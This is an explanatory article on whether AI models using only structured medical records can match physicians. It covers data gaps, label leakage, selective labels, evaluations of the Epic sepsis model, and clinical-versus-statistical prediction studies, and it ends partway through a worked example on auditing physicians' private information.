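# Can AI match physicians from structured medical records alone, and should it stay in an auxiliary role?

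## What does a structured medical record contain, and what does it leave out?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. Its structured data consists of numbers and codes, such as age, pulse, laboratory results, and codes for diagnoses and drugs. Most medical prediction software relies heavily on this data because it fits directly into a statistical model. The rest of the file is unstructured data, which includes written notes, reports, images, and waveforms such as heart tracings.

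This division underlies a common argument that AI should assist physicians and not replace them. According to this argument, software that receives only the structured part of the record cannot match a physician, who also talks to and examines the patient. To catch up, it would need notes, images and fuller records. Goldman, Cogan and Goldman (2026) similarly argue in *Medical AI* that AI can reason only about what somebody has observed and digitised, so its output should inform the physician's conclusion, not replace it. Professional bodies hold much the same view of AI's role. The World Medical Association (2025) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports human capabilities. The American Medical Association adopted policies supporting a similar role for AI in June 2026, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*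 (2026).

The argument combines two questions, what the data allow and who should decide, which can have different answers. A system could match physicians and still need a signature, because someone must be accountable for the result. Software that performs much worse than physicians overall might still handle one narrow task safely on its own.

### One patient and her record

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with black stools, often a sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel. Within the hour, her structured record shows a pulse of 104, a blood pressure of 108/62, and a haemoglobin of 10.4 grams per decilitre. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls with bleeding and is usually 12 or more in a healthy woman. Codes from earlier visits list high blood pressure and knee arthritis.

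The physician in the room learns things the record leaves out. A heart clinic in a different hospital network prescribed the woman a blood thinner, which makes any bleed harder to stop. She looks grey and clammy. She took ibuprofen for her knee all last week, and on Tuesday she fainted. She looks after a husband with dementia and wants to be home tonight if that is at all safe.

None of this is in a coded field of her record. The blood thinner is structured data, but in somebody else's system. The faint may be in a triage note, as unstructured data. Her colour may be noted in a word such as "unwell", or not at all. What she wants is not recorded anywhere unless someone asks. Private information is whatever a physician knows about a patient that is absent from the data given to the model, and some of it comes only from the encounter itself. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical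 Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians taking a history ask follow-up questions based on the patient's answers, build the rapport that gets people to disclose sensitive things, and watch how the patient moves and behaves.

Only 13% of the clinical concepts in Dutch general practitioners' notes had a coded concept of similar meaning in the same patient's record, according to *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025). In the other direction, 42% of the coded concepts had a counterpart in the notes. The study covered 1.8 million patients and used software to pick out concepts, such as symptoms, drugs and tests, from the free text. The ratio of written concepts to coded events varied widely by illness, from almost 12 in depression visits to little more than 1 in diabetes visits. The count treats every concept alike,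 so it cannot separate a passing remark from a fact that would change treatment. Seinen, Kors and colleagues also trace the often-repeated figure that 80% of EHR data is unstructured to business data.

Smaller studies give more direct evidence that structured records omit important facts. *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* found that, among 136 women with the disease, clinicians had coded bloating or a swollen abdomen before the diagnosis in 14, while the free text mentioned it in 70. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites an audit at a London hospital trust during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the structured problem list contained only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses.

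Notes are not a complete or fully reliable record either. In the stroke registry used in *Decoding Complications*, 54.3% of recorded adverse events other than deaths appeared only in free text, 41.2% only in structured fields, and 4.5% in both. Most of the events that appeared only in text were of types the registry's form had no field for, such as pneumonia and delirium. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* found that coded and written diagnoses in dental records each matched the experts' judgment only about half the time.

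### How a record becomes model inputs

A statistical model needs the same columns for every patient, but one patient's record may have three haemoglobin results and another's none. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) used data from the first six hours of an intensive care unit (ICU) stay to estimate the risk of death. They started from the 256 most frequent bedside items and the 256 most frequent laboratory items, and kept the 317 that had numeric values. For each item they computed the mean, minimum, maximum, last value and number of measurements. Adding age and sex gave a row of 1,587 numbers for each patient.

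If the woman with black stools had haemoglobin readings of 10.4, 9.8 and 9.1 over six hours, the model would receive a mean of 9.8, a minimum of 9.1, a maximum of 10.4, a last value of 9.1 and a count of 3. It could still infer that her haemoglobin fell, because the last value equals the minimum, but not how quickly.

Suppose nobody measured her lactate, a marker of poor circulation. Ismukhamedova and colleagues would fill the four value columns with the training patients' average and leave the count at zero. Other teams fill gaps differently. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) looked closely at 84 studies of ICU models and found that 40 filled gaps crudely, such as by carrying the last value forward or entering a zero. Another 22 did not report their method.

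The zero count is included because a missing test carries information. Clinicians order tests when something worries them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in a high-risk class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. The time of a test is also informative. Hospitals draw routine blood early in the morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another time often reflects concern. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, when a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

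A structured record indirectly captures some of what the physician noticed, because it shows which tests were ordered and when. If a patient's grey face led a physician to order an extra blood test at three in the morning, the model can learn from that order even though the record leaves out the face. Some of a model's good results may therefore come from the judgment of the clinicians whose orders it learned from.

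Goldman and colleagues object that an algorithm treats whatever is absent from the record as if it did not exist. This is too strong for laboratory tests, where a count of zero shows that no result was recorded, but it is a reasonable objection for yes-or-no items. Ismukhamedova and colleagues, for example, entered a zero both when the ECG machine had not printed a given finding and when the patient had no ECG. A drug list coded the same way would not distinguish the woman with the unrecorded blood thinner from a woman who takes none.

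### MIMIC and the trouble with diagnosis codes

Much of the research on structured records uses one public database, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). Its records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which built it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers can use it after training and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 ICU stays between 2008 and 2022. Rockenschaub and colleagues found 572 studies that built models to predict deterioration in the ICU from structured data, and 344 of them used MIMIC.

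MIMIC-IV's structured data include vital signs, laboratory results, infusions, prescriptions, orders and billing codes. Its text is much more limited. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay after it ends, and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Unlike its predecessor MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV has no nursing notes or physicians' progress notes, and it has no admission notes. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found that radiology reports were the only usable text from the first six hours, and that only 19.6% of stays had one by then. If the woman with black stools had gone to intensive care in Boston, MIMIC-IV would hold every blood pressure reading and perhaps a report on a chest X-ray, but not the admitting doctor's description of her. A study that adds "notes" to an early MIMIC-IV prediction is therefore testing much narrower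 text than a physician's own notes.

Diagnosis codes cause the most trouble of any structured data, though they look the most informative. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that trained coders assign the dataset's diagnosis codes for billing, after reading the signed notes. The final list exists only after discharge. If the woman turns out to have a bleeding ulcer, her record for the admission will include that code, and a model that used it to "predict" the ulcer on her first evening would be using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Codes from earlier admissions mostly avoid this problem.

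Studies commonly make the mistake of predicting events within a hospital admission from that admission's diagnostic codes. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, starting with the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the MIMIC documentation warns against it.

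### Measuring accuracy

Imagine 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition that a model should catch. The model flags some of them. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 the result is:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
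|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A physician who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 40 out of 135, or about 0.30. Seven in ten alarms are false, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both sound good, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it nineteen to one. Even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same model would have a PPV of 0.67. If only 10 did, the PPV would be 0.07.

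Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold developers set for an alarm, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 patients form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* gives a median AUROC of 0.84 for prediction studies. A model with that AUROC would rank about 39,900 of the pairs correctly.

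Of the 84 studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues examined, 82 reported AUROC but only 45 reported PPV. Clinicians cannot tell from AUROC how many alarms will be false. AUROC also depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Some of the models that Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained ranked patients well but overstated the risk by up to 17 percentage points among the patients with the highest predicted risk.

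A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a valid test. Ramadan and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same admission, and it reached an AUROC of 0.976. The codes that counted most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

### Kinds of system, and the roles they can take

Four kinds of system come up in this field, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

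Bedside scores are the oldest of these tools. A clinician adds up points for a few measurements, as with SOFA and SAPS-II in intensive care or the Glasgow-Blatchford score for bleeding like the woman's. Trained prediction models also turn patient data into a probability, but a computer fits them to thousands of past cases, and they can use far more inputs. Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested both kinds on the same patients and measured AUROCs for predicting death within 30 days of 0.731 for SOFA, 0.793 for SAPS-II and 0.897 for their own model built on structured data. The comparison is a little unfair because the scores' designers meant them to describe groups of patients, not to forecast for individuals.

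Some AI systems recommend treatments, such as the AI Clinician for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), researchers showed clinicians its recommendations along with only the structured MIMIC-IV data on each patient, so they and the AI had roughly the same information. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Match Human Expertise in Long‐Term Periodontal Prognosis?*, by contrast, the AI worked from a limited set of structured variables while the clinicians had full dental charts and X-rays. Both designs are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and headlines about AI "matching" doctors rarely mention which one the researchers used.

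Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text. They can read the written parts of a record as well as the numbers, and can write diagnoses and plans. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), four LLMs scored higher than physicians on choosing tests and first treatments in primary care cases.

Any of these systems can work in more than one role. In an auxiliary role, AI advises, and a physician makes the decision and is responsible for it. A screen might show a 30% chance that the woman needs urgent treatment, and the physician weighs that against her colour, her faint and her wish to go home. Human-in-the-loop use only requires a person to review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. The software might draft the admission order and a nurse might sign it, which can take much less thought than deciding whether to admit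 her. In autonomous use, the AI's decision takes effect without a person reviewing that case first. The software would book the camera examination of her stomach or send her home.

Medical bodies tend to define these roles by who is held responsible. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* asks students to recognise the "auxiliary nature" of AI in diagnosis, and holds physicians primarily responsible when their failure to review its output leads to malpractice. The World Medical Association is stricter about who reviews, requiring a licensed "physician-in-the-loop" to review all AI outputs before they affect care and to keep final authority over them. But the same statement allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, as long as a human remains accountable. Taken literally, the two passages conflict, because an output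 that a physician has reviewed is not independent. They are consistent only if a person can be accountable for a case that nobody looked at, for instance by having approved the system and the limits within which it runs.

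## Do models built on structured records match physicians' judgement?

Researchers who report that a model "matches" physicians can mean one of three things. The model may reach the same decisions as physicians, predict patient outcomes such as death within a month, or improve outcomes once a hospital starts using it.

Models built on structured records do best at prediction. In most direct comparisons since the 1950s, formulas have forecast outcomes at least as well as clinicians, and often better. The evidence that these models improve care is weaker, with few trials and mixed results. Agreement with physicians is easy to achieve but means little, because a model that copies physicians repeats their shared mistakes. Good prediction scores also need checking, because structured records partly reflect what physicians already suspected, and a model may be relying on those suspicions.

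The woman with black stools shows how a model can achieve one of these results without the others. Developers could train a model on past emergency visits to predict whether a physician would admit her, or train another to predict whether she will need a transfusion or die. They could also introduce a model in half of a region's emergency departments and compare deaths with the other half a year later. A model might perfectly match the decisions of physicians who admit far too many patients. It might also predict death very accurately among patients whom no treatment can save, without helping any of them.

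### Learning from physicians' decisions

Suppose physicians rarely test for a heart attack unless the patient has chest pain. Most patients in the training data with only nausea and breathlessness would then be untested. A model trained to predict testing would give such patients low scores, and researchers who measure its agreement with physicians would count those scores as correct.

Random errors are less of a problem. If one physician is careless late on Fridays and another after a night shift, their mistakes follow no pattern in the patients' data, so training averages them out. A model can therefore be more consistent than the physicians it learned from, but it also learns any mistake that most of them make.

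Physicians may also differ so much that it is unclear whom to copy. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, studied doctors in China who judged at free pre-pregnancy check-ups whether a couple was at high risk of an abnormal birth. Doctors with at least 300 judgements gave that label to an average of 23.6% of the couples whose outcome turned out normal, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across doctors. Some doctors labelled almost every couple high-risk and others almost none. A model trained on these labels would learn a mix of habits that few individual doctors have.

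### Outcomes that only some patients have on record

Training a model on outcomes avoids copying physicians' judgement, but outcomes are recorded only for patients whom physicians chose to test, treat or admit, which is known as the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, physicians test 200 for a heart attack and find that 40 are having one. They send the other 800 home, including 16 with undetected heart attacks. If developers count all 800 as healthy, a model that correctly flags the 16 is scored as raising 16 false alarms, and a model that misses them looks better. Developers could instead train only on the 200 tested patients, but physicians chose those patients partly for reasons outside the record. Two patients can have identical records, and the physician tests one because he looks grey. The model learns the grey patient's risk and applies it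 to both, so it overstates the risk of people whom physicians sensibly sent home.

Sepsis research has this problem because no single test settles the diagnosis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used the standard Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage plus a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected was counted as not having it.

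The definition can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The model's alerts were live at the hospitals studied. If an alert led a physician to order a culture and start antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition, and the alert became more likely to count as correct.

The Sepsis-3 definition also puts the onset of sepsis later than clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read patient descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time set by the definition. A model that predicts this onset four hours ahead may therefore be three hours behind the clinicians.

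Predicting death avoids most of these difficulties, because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone ordered a test. But whether a patient dies depends on treatment as well as illness. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous.

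### When the record already contains the suspicion

Orders reveal what physicians suspect, so a model can score well by inferring those suspicions from the orders. Its predictions then repeat what the physician already thinks, a problem called circularity.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with survival, whatever the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and in 118 of these the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did. They argue that the ordering process becomes a source of information about the patient if researchers model it explicitly.

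An abnormal white blood cell count usually means infection or some other illness. But Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that patients with an abnormal count from a routine blood draw survive longer, on average, than patients with a normal count from blood drawn at an unusual hour.

They then tested how far a model could get on physicians' actions alone. Their data were the billing charges from the first day of 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals, plus basic details such as age and the type of provider. The charges show that a patient had a blood test for heart damage and received aspirin, but not the result of the test. They compared their models with published ones that used complete records, including notes and laboratory values:

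| Outcome | AUROC, charges only | AUROC, complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges alone achieved 78% to 89% of the complete record's improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data. The comparison is also loose because the published models came from only two hospitals.

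Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe models of this kind as "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians. I think the results support a slightly weaker claim.

Physicians order tests in response to the same pulse and blood pressure that a model could read directly, so a model given the complete record might reach a similar score without relying on the orders. The results do establish that a model must score higher than the charges alone to show that it can give a physician new information.

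The distinction matters most when a suspicion turns out to be wrong. A physician who fears a heart attack orders a blood test, and it comes back normal. She is reassured, but a model that gives weight to the order may still show a high risk. She may then order more tests to find out why the risk is high.

Circularity does no harm when the user isn't the physician. A forecast of how many patients will still be in hospital on Friday is just as useful to a bed manager if it relies on physicians' suspicions. Some developers now check how much of a model's accuracy comes from the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does this for a model of blood tests in cancer patients.

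### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied example is a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a US company that sells EHR software. The first version calculated a weighted sum of items from the structured record, converted it to a score from 0 to 100, and updated the score every 20 minutes. The inputs included antibiotics, although a physician who gives antibiotics usually already suspects infection.

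Hundreds of hospitals adopted a commercial sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then measured an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, far below what the company had reported. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

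*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The study used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and scored the same model on three sets of predictions.

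| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. In the remaining window, about 5% of alerts were correct, which is about as accurate as picking patients at random, since roughly 5% of all patients had sepsis.

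Circularity explains only part of the fall, because there is less data of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used no clinicians' orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar details, and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method probably lowered the figures too. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score, and patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high score by chance, since they typically stayed 86 hours while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5.

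In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. It performs much better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the sepsis cases it caught, the model alerted a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

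Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the Epic sepsis model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so its scores could not influence clinicians' orders. Its AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was the same for predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate order. The criticism that the Epic model only reflects clinicians' own judgement was therefore fair for the first version but is mostly wrong for the second.

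That performance is still some way from matching a physician's. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68.1% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75.

False alarms are the larger problem. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

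Even these figures may overstate performance, because they count patients and not individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version both ways on the same 31,951 stays. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged on each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged on whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Per-patient scores are higher partly because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

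Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour window, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early alert could silence a later one that came just before sepsis set in. They tested Epic's model without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues retrained theirs and measured an AUROC of 0.84 with the same window, so retraining probably accounts for much of the difference.

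Physicians did not estimate the risk for the same patients in any of these evaluations. The evaluations compare the time of an alert with the time of an order, which is a fair test of whether the model is early but not of whose judgement is better.

### Does using the alerts help patients?

A model's accuracy does not determine whether it helps in practice. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the first Epic model. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used the model, and they considered it useless or even a "competitor". It predicted the final diagnosis, but their difficulty lay earlier, in deciding what to suspect and which tests to order. Six people is a small sample, but their complaint is consistent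 with the finding on antibiotics.

Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published better outcomes for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A randomised trial supports that reply. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) showed the alerts to physicians and pharmacists for some emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital and not for others. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner, after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. The trial had only about 600 patients at one hospital, but it shows that a mediocre predictor can be useful if somebody, here a pharmacist, has the job of acting on it.

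Larger-scale evidence comes from a different model, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers tested in five hospitals over two years (Mayo Clinic Platform, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, 2022). In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported on patients with sepsis for whom the alert came before any antibiotic. After adjustment for severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

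The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster in clear cases, which may also be easier to treat. The result is encouraging, but a trial that randomised whole hospitals would give much stronger evidence.

### Physicians against formulas

Direct comparisons between clinicians and formulas are much older than machine learning. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies on predicting outcomes such as students' grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In nearly all of them, a simple statistical rule did at least as well as the experts.

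In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the two about equal in the rest. The clinicians' experience made no difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from a patient interview.

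That last finding complicates the argument that physicians outperform models because they talk to patients. Extra information helps physicians only if they give it the right weight, and the vivid details that come up in an interview are easy to overweight.

But the literature deals more with combining information than with collecting it. A formula in these studies could include a clinician's rating of how ill the patient looked, which required a clinician to see the patient. Meehl himself thought clinicians should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and they know he has just broken his leg. The dispute is over how often physicians really have such decisive information and how often they only think they do.

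In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) tried to answer this question for heart attacks. They trained a model on emergency visits to predict the result of a heart test, then looked for patients whom physicians had treated differently from what the model implied. A physician who tests a low-risk patient, or sends a high-risk one home, may know something the record omits. If so, the patients' later health should show that the physician was right.

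Physicians' testing decisions often did not match the model's risk predictions. Physicians tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and the tests seldom found anything. They also left many high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to have heart attacks and other serious cardiac events, including deaths, at high rates. The study used these later events to address the problem of selective labels, since untested patients have no test results.

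The untested patients may have been too frail to benefit from a test, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this with a natural experiment. Some emergency shifts test more than others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck. Patients with a high predicted risk were less likely to die if they arrived during a shift that tested more, while those with a low predicted risk did not benefit. Money or fear of lawsuits can't easily explain why physicians test both too much and too little, since these should shift testing in only one direction. The researchers suggest that physicians think about risk too simply and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

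Feng and colleagues went from comparing models with physicians to replacing physicians, at least on paper. Their method uses the ROC curve, which plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every alarm threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unaffected patients the model flags, and the AUROC is the area under the curve. A doctor who only says yes or no has a single point on the same chart. If that point lies below the curve, the model has some threshold at which it would catch more cases with no more false alarms.

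Many studies average doctors' sensitivities and false positive rates, compare the result with a model's curve, and conclude that the model is better. Feng and colleagues point out that this average is misleading. Suppose a model catches 40% of cases at a false positive rate of 10%, 62% at 30%, and 76% at 50%. One doctor flags few patients and exactly matches the model at the 10% rate, while another flags many and exactly matches it at the 50% rate. Their average is a sensitivity of 58% at a false positive rate of 30%, which is below the model's 62% even though neither doctor is worse than the model.

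They therefore compared doctors one at a time. The typical doctor had made only about 400 judgements, so a good doctor could look poor by chance. To allow for this, they marked a doctor for replacement only when there was a 95% probability that the model was better. Their model, trained on the check-up data, had a modest AUROC of just over 0.68, but it still outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. They marked for replacement 51.2% of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

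In a separate part of the data, the model decided for the replaced doctors' patients and the other doctors decided for their own. Compared with the doctors alone, this raised sensitivity by 46.6% and cut the false positive rate by 10.1%. A more refined version, which chose between doctor and model case by case, did no better.

The design has a weakness that favours the model. A doctor's warning may lead a couple to get treatment before conceiving, and if the baby is then healthy, the warning counts as a false alarm. The study also does not support replacing every doctor, since the model was not clearly better than more than half of them.

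### Large language models on tables

LLMs work on text, so researchers have to convert tables of patient records into text, for example a list of diagnoses with the patient's age at each. In 2025 several groups tested whether LLMs given such text outperform simpler models, but did not include physicians in the comparison.

*EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on eleven kinds of task using structured records. The best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 98% on one task of finding entries that met a condition and 100% on arithmetic with the values. But on tasks that needed medical judgement, no model did much better than guessing, with best AUROCs of 0.587 for predicting death, 0.562 for predicting disease and 0.529 for recommending drugs.

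Those figures come from computer-generated patients, whose deaths follow a simulator's rules, so the tables may have contained little to learn from. But Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real intensive care records. The LLMs also had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, which lowers AUROC.

*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple counting method with an LLM method on real records. It tested them on eight outcomes, including readmission, transfer to intensive care and a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. The simple method counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and drug appeared in the past year and how often before that, then fed the 776 counts to a standard prediction model. In the LLM method, one model summarised the record and a second program made predictions from the summary. The counting method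 had the higher AUROC on five outcomes and the LLM method on three. Counting discards the order of events and nearly all the detail, so the close result suggests that the data limited performance more than the method did.

Whether specialised models outperform LLMs depends on how much data the specialised models are trained on. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-IV's structured data. The best specialised model had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on the full dataset, but 0.80 when trained on only ten cases. OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o reached 0.86 with no training on the task. The order was the same for readmission, with 0.83 for a fully trained model, 0.74 for the LLM DeepSeek-R1 and 0.70 for the best model trained on ten cases. The test set was small, and the scores have a margin of error of several points either way.

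All of these LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger, so the scores should be treated as a minimum. A stronger LLM may reason better about a lactate result, but it cannot recover one that was never measured. On this evidence, a hospital with thousands of past cases had little reason to prefer an LLM for structured records, but a hospital with only ten cases of a new disease had good reason to use one.

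## Do physicians use information that the structured record lacks?

Physicians learn things from talking to and examining patients that are not in the record, but Grove and colleagues' results suggest that they do not always use this information well. The best direct evidence on whether it helps them comes from emergency patients with the same kind of bleeding as the woman with black stools. Physicians' decisions about whom to admit contained useful information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score alone was arguably more accurate than the physicians. But they seem to have added only a little, and part of that may have come from structured data that the score leaves out.

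### The argument as a formula

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned the claim that physicians know more into a hypothesis that data can reject. They write a patient's outcome as

Y = f(X, U) + noise

Y could be 1 if the patient needs urgent treatment and 0 if not. X is all the data an algorithm receives, and U is the physician's private information. The function f gives the expected outcome from X and U, and nobody has to know its form. The physician's prediction, Ŷ, also depends on X and U, but through a different function and with its own noise, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep.

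An algorithm can use X but not U, so the physician can add something to every possible algorithm only if U affects both the outcome and the physician's prediction. The woman's blood thinner affects her outcome regardless, but it affects the prediction only if the physician asks about it and takes the answer into account. A patient's confident manner might sway the physician even if it has nothing to do with the bleeding.

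The null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the physician's prediction Ŷ are independent given the patient's recorded data X. This means that among patients with the same data, the physician's prediction gives no further information about the outcome. If the evidence contradicts this, physicians are adding information that no algorithm trained on X could supply.

### Why a less accurate physician can still add information

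Alur and colleagues illustrate the point with an artificial example. The outcome is X + U + noise, where X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, U is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. An algorithm given only X does best by predicting X. Its average squared error is the variance of U plus the variance of the noise, which is 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33.

The expert has both X and U but counts each only as +1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. She sums the two and introduces noise of her own with a variance of 1. The coarse counting adds 1/3 to her error for each variable and the two sources of noise add 1 each, so her error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's.

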